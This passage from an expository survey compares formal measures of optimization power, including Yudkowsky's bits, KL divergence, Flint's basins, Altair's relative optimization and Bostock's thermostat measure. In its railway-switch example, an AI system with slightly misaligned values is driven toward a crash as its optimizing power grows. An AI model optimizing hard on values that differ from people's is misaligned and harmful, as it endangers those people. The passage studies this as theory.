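The only choice left is the unit. If the utilities are multiplied by a constant, the unit must be too. For example, one could divide by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This measure satisfies all six requirements whenever those outcomes differ in utility, and it is just expected utility on a standard scale.

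MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this "moderately strong evidence" against any measure that is both interesting and well behaved. The unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities in subtle ways, which leaves more room for such a measure than one might expect. Suppose exactly one outcome is worth anything, and a system reaches it for certain. If the unit is the gap in utility between success and failure, a success with a baseline probability of one in a thousand scores 0.999 and one with a probability of one in a million scores 0.999999, so rarity barely affects the score. If the unit is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, much as the readers of Altair's 2012 post suggested, the scores are about 32 and 1,000. These scores reflect how improbable the success was, but they aren't in bits, they don't add for independent successes, and they break down when the baseline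 leaves no uncertainty about utility.

The result also covers only a single step from a baseline to an outcome. Claude Shannon required that the information in two independent events be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought a similar rule for a sequence of optimization events was the most promising thing to try next, but they did not work one out.

One commenter rejected the rules that tie the score to expected utility. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to maximize income could take a menial job or get away with an armed robbery, and the job pays more. The commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimization. A reply suggested that we may want to credit only useful optimization, however difficult the useless kind is. The objection applies equally to Yudkowsky's bits, which also give a smaller income a lower score regardless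 of how the person got it.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Garrabrant's proposal drops linearity and keeps the other five formal requirements. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, suggested starting with a measure of how much an action changes the world, without regard to any goal. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used KL divergence for this. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

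D(*P*‖*Q*) = the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

D(*P*‖*Q*) is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If outcomes follow *P* but someone encodes them with the best code for *Q*, D(*P*‖*Q*) is the average number of extra bits used per outcome.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits, with the fair coin first. With the biased coin first, it is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. If the biased coin is replaced by a coin that always lands heads, the divergence is 1 bit with that coin first and infinite with the fair coin first. It is infinite because a code built for the coin that always lands heads has no description for tails, and the fair coin lands tails half the time.

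Garrabrant's measure scores an action by the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would give at least as much expected utility as the action achieved. A robot that tidies a room and also rearranges the neighbour's garden, which is irrelevant to its goal, gets no credit for the garden, because a smaller change would have achieved as much expected utility. If an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change to the resulting distribution that would bring expected utility back to at least the baseline level.

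This measure gives a sensible answer for the three states in the opening example. When the middle state is worth 99, reaching it with certainty scores about 1.55 bits. When it is worth 1, reaching it with certainty scores about −0.58 bits, because the baseline's average of 33.7 is much better.

These figures use the order in *Optimisation Measures*, which puts the baseline first when an action improves on it. A coin that a system has biased to 90% heads then scores 0.74 bits if the goal is heads, and a coin certain to land heads scores infinity. A serious drawback of this order is that every system certain to reach the best outcome, when the baseline left it uncertain, scores infinity, whether the baseline probability was one half or one in a trillion. With the baseline second, such a system scores log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the best outcome's baseline probability, the same as on Yudkowsky's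 measure. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human judgements, the most common penalty in training language models also uses this order, with the new model first and the reference model second. This penalty is large when the new model gives substantial probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference model.

Neither order of the two distributions makes the divergence linear. A system that fixes the coin on heads 80% of the time, and leaves it fair otherwise, produces heads 90% of the time. With the baseline second, averaging the two cases would give 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 bits, but the divergence is 0.53 bits. So no single outcome has a score of its own. An observer can count Yudkowsky's bits after watching a system run once, but applying Garrabrant's measure also requires knowing how likely the system was to produce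 other outcomes.

### A dial for optimizing power

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work along these lines, treats power as an input. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes an initial distribution, a value function and a number *k*, called optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. At *k* = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As *k* grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to the best available states. The paper's main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(*k* × value) and then rescales the results to add up to one.

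In one of their examples, an AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The system assigns the same values, except that it gives the crash 1. If the four settings start out equally likely, the average value to people is 0.5. A Boltzmann optimizer with the system's values lowers this average to about 0.49 at *k* = 1 and 0.26 at *k* = 10. The average approaches 0 as *k* increases without limit.

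The number *k* depends on the unit of value, since doubling all the system's values has the same effect as doubling *k*. It can be converted to bits by taking the KL divergence between the Boltzmann optimizer's distribution and the initial distribution, in that order. This is Garrabrant's measure with the order reversed, and it doesn't depend on the unit of value. The Boltzmann optimizer's distribution has the smallest such divergence of any distribution with the same expected value. For the railway, *k* = 1 gives 0.03 bits and *k* = 10 gives 0.95 bits, out of a possible 2.

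### Scores for agents

Two other measures use utilities or rewards and look similar, but they quantify different things. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a formula for their definition of intelligence, averages the reward an agent can expect to collect over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The village idiot with the bank password would score poorly, because the password is useless in nearly all of those environments. Bits of optimization instead describe one result in one world, where the password may be worth a great deal.

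In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at one end and turns toward the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. For each level of success, they find the most random behaviour that reaches it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and competence. They then choose the level whose behaviour best predicts what the mouse actually does, and score how much better that prediction is than random guessing. The mouse scores 0.19 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

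This measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It doesn't depend on the zero or unit of utility, but a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always runs toward it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. The maximum score depends on how many options the system has, not on how rare the outcome is, so someone who reliably presses the best-world button instead of the taco button scores 1 bit, however improbable the best world was.

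The score still depends on how difficult the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where the agent earned a reward for reaching a goal region. As they widened the region from one square to four, the scores of the best policies fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When they searched for a utility function instead of supplying one, the scores stayed high, because the policies had been heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour well.

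The result depends on which variables the researcher examines. If the utility function can be chosen flexibly enough, any system that acts predictably is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded that a score measures only the evidence from the chosen variables, and that a low score may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong ones.

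### Altair's case for orderings alone

By 2023 Altair had abandoned the approach of his 2012 post. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that optimization is just a state moving up an ordering, and that utility functions belong to agents. An agent needs a utility function because it has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, and Armstrong had pointed out that an ordering alone can't rank such actions.

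Altair argued that many optimizing systems don't make this choice. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whichever direction reduces its error, without comparing gambles. In natural selection, mutations arise at random, and some of the organisms that carry them die. He granted that someone might find a way to describe these processes as calculating an expected utility, but he had never needed to.

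Others in the discussion weren't convinced that such numbers are useful only for agents. One person imagined a ball that rolls down a hill and gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. Those frequencies could serve as weights for the states, which would give the ball something like a utility function. The same person noted, though, that it would be somewhat circular to derive the weights from what the ball usually does and then use them to measure how well it has done. Altair replied that he was working with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory from a given start, so the question of how often something happens didn't arise.

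Much of his argument depends on that restriction. Armstrong's complaint and the counterexample with states worth 0, 3 and 4 both concern averages over uncertain outcomes. A single known trajectory requires no averaging, so an ordering with a baseline is enough to calculate how many bits the system has gained by any moment. The number of bits is still the same whether a middle state is worth 99 or 1, but if that difference matters, the observer can add ranks between the states and give them baseline probabilities.

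## Optimization as the behaviour of a dynamical system

Yudkowsky's measure depends only on the state a system has reached. Flint's definition, in *The ground of optimization*, also depends on how the system got there and what it would have done if disturbed. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so builders, their lumber and the building site make up one system. For example, if someone knocks down a few walls overnight, the builders put them back up.

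### Balls, solvers and trees

A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, even if someone pushes it on the way down. It doesn't get there if it starts beyond the rim or if someone reshapes the ball into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The system can now cope with a barrier across the slope, because the robot can lift the ball over it. But the system is also fragile in new ways, since a tiny change to the robot's memory might stop the robot or make it push the ball uphill.

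His numerical example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (*x*² − 2)². If the current estimate is overwritten mid-run, the next steps move it back toward 1.414. Overwriting most variables in a running program ruins the answer or crashes the program.

Flint's code works only for some first guesses, although he writes that the first guess can be any number. With his step size of 0.001, any guess between 0.1 and 15 reaches the square root of two. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 30 produces larger and larger numbers until the program fails. The example still fits the definition, but its basin has edges, as Flint says all basins do.

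A tree grows toward its full size whether it starts as a seed, a sapling or a stump. Cutting off a branch changes the final shape but not the tendency to grow, so the target is a large set of shapes, though a tiny fraction of all the ways to arrange the same atoms. It is hard to attribute the optimizing to the DNA alone, because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects the tree.

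Flint excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push, and a table of moving billiard balls, which come to rest in different places if someone moves one of them. Excluding the billiard table is doubtful, because "all the balls are at rest" describes a very small part of the space of positions and velocities, and the balls reach it however often someone moves one. Whether the table qualifies therefore depends on the target, so the definition needs a target as an input, much as Yudkowsky's measure needs an ordering.

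A critical review posted under the essay argues that the clause about disturbances is redundant. If a system's future depends only on its present state, a ball pushed to a new spot behaves exactly like one that started there, so it will reach the bottom as long as it is still inside the basin. The reviewer also thinks the definition misses what makes agents special, which is that they can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one they are in.

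Flint names three properties that could be quantified. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into an optimizing part and an optimized part. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. He doesn't calculate any of them, or say how small the target has to be or how fast the system must approach it. A fixed target set is also a poor fit for some goals. Flint himself gives the example of a person trying to make money, who would always prefer a higher bank balance.

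### Gains along a trajectory

An ordering copes with goals that have no upper limit, but as *Order-theoretic optimization* points out, it shows only whether a trajectory is rising, and comparing the strength of two trajectories usually takes something more, such as a probability measure. Altair supplies a baseline distribution. Let *p*ₓ be the total baseline probability of the states at least as good as *x*, and *p*ᵧ the same for *y*. If a system goes from *x* to *y*, then

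relative optimization = log₂(1/*p*ᵧ) − log₂(1/*p*ₓ) = log₂(*p*ₓ/*p*ᵧ).

The gain is positive if the system has moved up the ordering, negative if it has moved down, and zero if it has stayed in the same state or reached a tied one. With eight equally likely states, going from the third-worst (0.42 bits) to the second-best (2 bits) gains 1.58 bits, and going back loses 1.58. Gains over successive stretches add up if the baseline stays the same.

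We can apply this measure to Flint's ball. Suppose that lower is better, that under the baseline the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the valley, and that the lowest patch makes up a millionth of the valley's area. Reaching that patch then scores about 20 bits. A ball that starts at the median height already has 1 bit, so it gains about 19 on the way down.

Some systems move up an ordering by default, and one may want to know whether a particular trajectory did better than that. In his toolbox draft, Altair therefore takes a set of starting states, runs the system from each for the same length of time, and averages the gains. Then

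counterfactual optimization = this trajectory's relative optimization − the average relative optimization.

On Dynasys, suppose again that crater floors cover a thousandth of the surface, and that every probe ends up on one. If the probes land at random, they start with about 1.4 bits on average and finish with about 10, an average gain of about 8.5. A probe that landed on the highest ground started with 0 bits and gained 10, so its counterfactual optimization is about 1.4. A probe that landed at 4 bits gained 6, so it scores about −2.6. The two scores differ only because the probes landed in different places.

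So the subtraction removes the effect that the craters have on every probe, as intended. Measuring what a motor adds would require starting states that include probes without motors. Altair suggests using all possible starting states or a sample of them, but the result depends heavily on which states are used, just as the number of bits depends on the baseline.

### The cap that keeps water in

A bottle cap is the standard hard case for definitions of optimization. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved much better with the system than without it. Water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, so under such a definition the cap optimizes for keeping water in. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed.

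Suppose states with more water in the bottle rank higher, and a full bottle scores 30 bits. After a month of evaporation and knocks, an open bottle has fallen to 20 bits and a capped one is still at 30. The capped bottle's relative optimization is 0, because it hasn't moved in the ordering. But if nearly all the starting states in the comparison are open bottles, the average gain is close to −10, so the capped bottle's counterfactual optimization is close to +10. If all the starting states are capped bottles, its counterfactual optimization is 0.

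Altair wrote that his measures let us talk about bottle caps as optimizers much more precisely. A commenter thought a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change, and so was surprised that Altair brought it up under counterfactual optimization rather than robustness. Flint excludes the cap for much the same reason. The water starts in the target set and stays there, but a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Unlike an ordinary cap, it would stay on even if people tried to remove it.

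The commenter is right that robustness is what excludes the cap. Counterfactual optimization measures how much difference the cap makes, and 10 bits is a reasonable value for that, but something can make a large difference without optimizing anything.

The converse can happen too, as Filan pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem responsible for an act even though something would have made them do it anyway. For example, a robot might tidy a room while a second robot waits in the cupboard, ready to do the job if the first doesn't. Removing the first robot would make no difference to the room, even though it is plainly the one optimizing.

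Filan admits that the cap isn't a very compelling counterexample, since Yudkowsky's requirement of a short description rules it out: it's simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object than as something with a goal. His example of his own liver is harder to dismiss. The liver is complicated, and his bank balance would be much lower without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star is the part that orbits.

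Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, so that one could find an optimizer by inspecting a program without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

### Flipping cells in the Game of Life

Until someone does, one can disturb a system and watch what happens. Altair proposes Conway's Game of Life as a test bed. It is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that keeps emitting gliders.

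Altair would rank boards by how many gliders they contain. Starting with a gun on an otherwise empty board, one flips a single cell, runs the board for 1,000 steps and counts the gliders, then does the same for every other cell. A histogram of the gliders lost would show how badly single-cell changes disrupt the gun. He expects most flips to eliminate either no gliders or almost all of them. His draft leaves the calculation to be done, and it is unclear whether anyone has done it since.

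Part of the result follows from the rules. A dead cell brought to life more than two cells away from any other live cell has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next step, and none of the cells around it has the three live neighbours it would need to come alive. Bill Gosper's glider gun, the best known, fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells, so only flips inside a box of 40 by 13, or 520 cells, can matter. On a board of a million cells, at least 99.9% of the flips are therefore harmless, however delicate the gun is. An empty board would also count as perfectly robust, because every flip on it disappears in one step. The histogram is therefore informative only when it is restricted to the 520 cells.

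Whether a pattern recovers also depends on which cells are flipped. A square block of four live cells regrows any one that is removed, because the gap has exactly three live neighbours, but a passing glider can destroy the block. Another pattern, the eater, can absorb a glider and restore itself. Krakovna and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), use small examples like these to study Flint's concepts of robustness and retargetability.

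For a system with continuous variables, Altair considers measuring how fast the relative optimization changes as each part of the starting state varies. But the rates for different variables may not be comparable, because a metre of position and a unit of momentum have no common scale. He prefers to spread a probability distribution over the starting states and look at the spread of results. His reason is that people care about robustness because they don't know exactly what state a system is in.

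The same experiment might locate an optimizer, which Dovetail defines as a region of a system that the system's optimization can be attributed to. If changing some cells ruins the result and changing others doesn't, Altair would say the optimizer is in the first group. Some optimization has no such location. If someone sterilized any one square mile of the Earth's surface, life would spread back over it, so evolution isn't located in any one square mile.

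He notices that a change might also create a new pattern that flies in and destroys the gun, even though the empty cells where the pattern formed weren't part of the optimizer. Changing one cell at a time should avoid most such cases.

Filan's liver example is a more serious problem for this test. Destroying the liver ends the money-making, so the test would count the liver as part of the optimizer, along with the heart and perhaps the bank's computers. The test finds the parts a system needs, but many of those may not steer it. A stricter test, suggested by Flint's retargetability, could look for changes that alter the system's destination without making it less reliable at getting there. A small change to the robot's memory can send the ball to a different place just as reliably, while damage to its battery only stops the robot. However, a crater or a tree might have no part that passes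 this stricter test.

### How much variation a thermostat removes

Bostock's measure avoids both orderings and baselines. It applies to a causal network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. As Bostock summarizes it in *Mathematically defined optimization captures a lot of useful information*, one chooses a past variable *p*, a future variable *f*, and a part *A* of the network that may be optimizing *f*. One then makes a tiny change to *p* and finds how much *f* changes, first with *A* free to respond and then with *A* frozen at the values it would have had without the change. The measure is

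Op(*A*; *p*, *f*) = −log((d*f*/d*p* with *A* free) / (d*f*/d*p* with *A* frozen)).

The measure is positive if *A*'s response shrinks the effect of the change and negative if the response amplifies it. If *A* has no information about *p*, it can't respond, so the two rates are equal and the measure is zero. A rigid bottle cap scores zero because it stays the same wherever the water molecules go.

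In Bostock's first example, a room starts at 35 degrees with its thermostat set to 25. At each step, the thermostat registers how far the room is above 25, and the room cools by 1% of the previous reading. Bostock raised the starting temperature by 0.001 degrees and ran the model for 1,000 steps. With the thermostat frozen, the room stays 0.001 degrees warmer than it would have been. With the thermostat free, the difference shrinks about 25,000-fold, so the measure is about 10.1 nats, or 14.6 bits. Doubling the thermostat's strength roughly doubles the measure. Adding a huge regular swing in temperature doesn't affect it, because the swing is the same with and without the extra 0.001 degrees and cancels out.

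Relative optimization in this model is also 14.6 bits if temperatures closer to 25 rank higher and the baseline spreads them evenly around 25, because the room goes from 10 degrees away from 25 to about 0.0004 degrees away.

The two measures give different results for a more realistic thermostat, which runs at full power unless the room is within a degree of the setting. While it is cooling a very hot room at full power, a slightly hotter start doesn't change what it does, so Bostock's measure is zero even as the room approaches 25 degrees. To measure the thermostat's strength, Bostock adds up the share of variation it removes over all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. In ten units of time, a thermostat that can change the temperature by one degree per unit removes 19.96 degrees of variation, while one with half the strength removes 9.98.

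Bostock then tried the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of convection that is chaotic at some settings. At a setting where all three variables settle to zero, the measure for the first variable's effect on the second is negative. In the standard equations, a disturbance in the second variable close to zero dies away at a rate of 1 per unit of time if the first is frozen, but at only about 0.18 if the first can respond, because the response feeds part of the disturbance back. The measure is negative because the first variable slows this convergence. For another pair of variables, the two rates of change had opposite signs for a while, so their ratio was negative and its logarithm wasn't a real number.

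In a chaotic setting, where small differences grow enormously, the measure fluctuated wildly but mostly drifted downward. The drift makes some sense, since the variables in a chaotic system spread one another out. Smaller initial changes gave much the same curves, which suggested to Bostock that the measure is at least well defined there. But it swings too much from one moment to the next to be a useful guide to how strongly anything is optimizing. The measure is also entirely local. It describes how a thermostat handles tiny changes around one history, but not how far the room's temperature could stray before the thermostat could no longer correct it, which Flint's basin describes.

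### When the average gain must be zero

For a large class of systems, the gains and losses in relative optimization cancel exactly. Suppose the dynamics preserve the baseline distribution. This means that if one draws a starting state from the baseline and runs the system for any length of time, the resulting state also follows the baseline distribution. The average number of bits at the end must then equal the average at the start, since both are averages of the same quantity over the same distribution. (Both are finite, because a blind draw never averages more than 1.44 bits.) It follows that

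average relative optimization = average final bits − average initial bits = 0.

The argument doesn't depend on the ordering, so the result holds for every ordering. For example, suppose a rule moves each of the same eight equally likely states up one place, except the best, which it sends back to the worst. Seven of the eight starting states gain between 0.19 and 1 bit each, for a total of exactly 3 bits, and the eighth loses 3 bits.

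This applies to much of physics. Liouville's theorem implies that an isolated system obeying classical mechanics preserves volume in the space of all its particles' positions and momenta. It therefore also preserves a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the states with a given energy, and the system gains no optimization power on average over those states.

Yet balls do roll to the bottoms of valleys, and there are three ways to describe how they gain. The first is to follow only part of the system. The ball loses energy to friction, which warms the ground and the air. If one follows the ball alone, many different starting states lead to nearly the same final state. The second is to follow the whole system but consider only some starting states, such as those in which the ball is high up and the ground is cool. In the eight-state example, leaving out the starting state that falls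 makes the average gain 3/7, or about 0.43 bits. The third is to use a baseline that the dynamics don't preserve, as with the fog-covered planet, where one expects probes to stay where they land.

Flint similarly concludes that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. Nearly all its possible configurations are close to maximum disorder, so a target set of maximally disordered states would be hardly smaller than the basin. Anything sealed in a chamber also eventually runs out of power and decays, so he suggests assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. *Defining optimization* raises a similar problem for ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the whole state space, and suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory. The zero average holds for a run of any length, whether or not the system is ergodic,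 but a single trajectory can still climb for a very long time.

If the comparison covers every starting state, weighted by a baseline that the dynamics preserve, the average gain is zero. Counterfactual optimization subtracts this average, so it is then the same as relative optimization.

### Working out the target from the behaviour

All of these measures except Bostock's take the ordering or the target as given. An observer who has only the trajectory could rank its last state above all others and claim a huge score. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires the supposed goal to shorten the total description of the observations.

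Altair's draft on detecting optimization makes a similar argument with probabilities. A fair coin is as likely to produce twenty heads in a row as any other particular sequence of twenty flips, but twenty heads would make most people suspect the coin. Altair gives a fair coin a prior probability of 0.999 and a coin that always lands heads 0.0001. The fair coin produces twenty heads about once in a million tries and the always-heads coin produces them every time, so after twenty heads the always-heads coin is about a hundred times as probable as the fair one. A coin could also be rigged to produce a particular jumbled sequence, but there are about a million possible sequences. If the coins rigged for each of them share a prior of 0.0001 equally, then after a jumbled sequence the fair coin is still about ten thousand times as probable as the coin rigged to produce it.

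To extend this to other patterns, Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A sequence that matches the binary digits of pi looks random, but a short program produces it, so it counts as special. Similarly, if a system reaches a state with a short description, some mechanism probably brought it there. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every output, so the test is an ideal rather than a procedure.

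Many optimized states aren't simple, but a short ordering on which they score highly still shortens their descriptions. A full-grown tree, for example, has thousands of leaves in haphazard places, and describing them all takes a long time. Suppose there are 2ⁿ equally likely states, and one of them scores *k* bits on some ordering. Only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states are at least as good, so one can identify the state by stating the ordering, which takes *c* bits, and then its place among those states, which takes *n* − *k* bits. This saves *k* − *c* bits, apart from a little bookkeeping.

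Suppose 1,000 coin flips come up heads 600 times. On the ordering "more heads is better", they score about 33 bits. If that ordering takes 10 bits to state, subtracting its length leaves about 23 bits, which is good evidence of a bias. If the observer instead ranks the exact sequence at the top, it scores 1,000 bits, but the ordering takes about 1,000 bits to state, so nothing is left. A large score on a short ordering therefore can't be explained by the observer choosing the ordering to fit the outcome. The subtraction doesn't help much with small scores, because the number of bits needed to state an ordering depends on the language used.

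Altair also expects short orderings because a system that stores its ordering inside itself uses only part of its state to do so, which means the ordering must be much smaller than a complete state. This reason doesn't apply to a crater, which stores no ordering. There is also some theoretical reason to expect simple end states. In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue that, under certain circumstances, the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely than others to have low complexity.

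None of this provides a method for finding the ordering. Altair's draft on inferring minimizers was meant to start with an easy case, but it breaks off after distinguishing orderings that have a lowest element from those that don't. *Can we infer the search space of a local optimiser* addresses the related question of whether the observed states of a system that improves by small steps are enough to infer the space in which those steps are small. One idea is to train a neural network to find such a space and treat failure as a hint that the system wasn't optimizing in that way.

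Altair doesn't think the gap matters much in practice, because people who measure optimization usually have an ordering in mind already. They either want something themselves or worry about a system that pushes the world away from what they want, and nobody worries about a system that pursues a random ordering.

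## Optimization power as bits per unit time

Relative optimization counts the bits a system gains between two states, but the formula doesn't include how long the system took. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* had a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's original measure. It doesn't include the number of trials, or how many of them had to run one after another, so the reader asked why Yudkowsky called it "power" and not, say, "factor".

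Altair's *Draft* keeps the word "power" but, as in physics, makes it a rate. If *B*(*t*) is the number of bits at time *t*, then

average power = (*B*(*t*₂) − *B*(*t*₁)) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁),

and the instantaneous power is the slope of the optimization curve, d*B*/d*t*. Because *B* = log₂(1/*p*), the slope is 1.44 times the proportional rate at which *p* is shrinking. A system with a constant power of one bit a day therefore halves *p* every day. Power is negative while a system is moving down its ordering.

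Suppose the rocket's steady flight from Dynasys takes eight months, and states closer to Earth rank higher. By the earlier figures, it gains 3 bits in the first four months, 3 in the next two and 3 in the seventh, so its average power over those periods is 0.75, 1.5 and 3 bits a month. Its instantaneous power, in bits a month, is 4.3 divided by the number of months left. Under the all-or-nothing ordering, the instantaneous power is zero before touchdown and infinite at touchdown, so only the average is informative.

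### How far the analogy with energy goes

Bits of optimization depend only on the system's state, just as a book on a shelf has the same potential energy whether someone lifted it straight up or carried it around the house first. A system that gains 5 bits, loses them and gains 5 again therefore has a net gain of 5 bits.

The zero point is partly a convention, as it is for voltage. Adding eight worse states to the eight equally likely states used earlier raises each original state's score by 1 bit, because it halves the share of states at least as good. The differences between the original states' scores stay the same, and so does the power of any system moving among those states.

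But if the eight new states go at the top of the ordering, the old best state falls from 3 bits to 0.83 while the old worst state stays at 0, so the same climb from worst to best gains fewer bits. A new baseline can therefore change both the number of bits gained and the power, unlike a new zero on a voltage scale, which never changes the difference between two terminals.

Bits of optimization also aren't conserved the way energy is. Suppose two rivals rank the eight states in opposite orders, and the world moves from the fourth-worst state to the best by the first rival's ordering. The first rival goes from 0.68 bits to 3, a gain of 2.32, while the second goes from 1 bit to 0. A joule of heat and a joule of motion are the same amount of energy, but bits on one ordering can't be converted into bits on another. The nearest thing to a conservation law is the earlier result that gains average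 zero over all starting states when the dynamics preserve the baseline.

*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* uses the same analogy but names a different term, "work". It groups each configuration with all those at least as good, and defines work as the difference in entropy between the group a process starts in and the group it ends in. When all configurations are equally likely, work equals relative optimization. Power is work divided by time, and dividing work by other resources gives bits per joule or bits per computing operation.

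The name "optimization work" helps with Armstrong's idiot king, since nobody expects the amount of work done to measure the ability of whoever did it. It fits less well in another respect, because pushing a crate around a room and back to where it began takes physical work, while a system that returns to its starting state has done no optimization work.

The same proposal suggests using the baseline to separate one optimizer's contribution from another's. For example, to measure what AI adds to a research project, the baseline could include the progress expected from the human researchers alone. If they had a one in sixteen chance of doing at least as well by the end of the year without the AI, the joint result scores 4 bits, and the average power is 4 bits a year.

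### What a bit costs in heat

Yudkowsky's essay connects bits of optimization to physics with the example of a switch that determines whether the world survives. Nobody knows whether the switch is on or off. Forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat radiated into space. People care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has improved according to their preference ordering.

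He argues that optimization is possible only because preferences divide the world this way, into variables people care about and places to dump entropy. Those places must also be able to absorb more entropy. If space were already at maximum entropy, it could not absorb the photon's, and the switch would be as likely to drift out of the safe position as into it.

*Physical Principles and Biology* (1998) gives the minimum heat released per bit erased as *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This is Landauer's principle. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt would cover about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second.

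Landauer's principle limits optimization power only under certain conditions. Suppose that all states are equally likely at the start, and that a system reliably ends up in the best millionth of them. Its entropy must then fall by at least 19.9 bits, and the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. But if a switch is certain to be off at the start, turning it on need not release any heat, because no information is erased. An observer whose baseline gives each position a probability of one half would still count 1 bit of optimization. Resetting a switch whose position is unknown must release heat, even if the switch has no effect on how the states are ranked and resetting it therefore adds no bits of optimization.

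Even where Landauer's limit applies, real optimizers use far more energy than the minimum it sets. At that minimum, forty bits would require about 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature, while a burning match releases roughly a thousand joules. Dividing a machine's energy consumption by the minimum energy per bit gives an enormous ceiling on bits erased per second, which is almost no help in predicting how fast the machine will improve the world by anyone's ordering.

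### What a bit of observation can add

A thermostat has to sense the temperature before it can correct it, which suggests that the rate of observation might limit optimization power. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit of this kind for entropy. They compare a controller that acts without looking at the system, which engineers call open-loop control, with one that observes first, which they call closed-loop control. The entropy of a system is the average number of bits needed to specify its state. Their theorem is

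Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Here Δ*H* is the reduction in the system's entropy, and the open-loop term is the largest reduction possible without observation. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller *C*, which is the number of bits of information the controller has about the state. Each observed bit therefore increases the largest possible reduction by at most one bit.

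In their simplest example, the system is a single bit, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it stays that way whatever the controller does without observing it. A controller that has observed the bit can flip it only when it is 1, which always leaves 0 and removes one bit of entropy. Observation is necessary here because both actions are reversible. If the controller could also force the bit to 0, it could do just as well without observing the bit, but this would release at least the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle.

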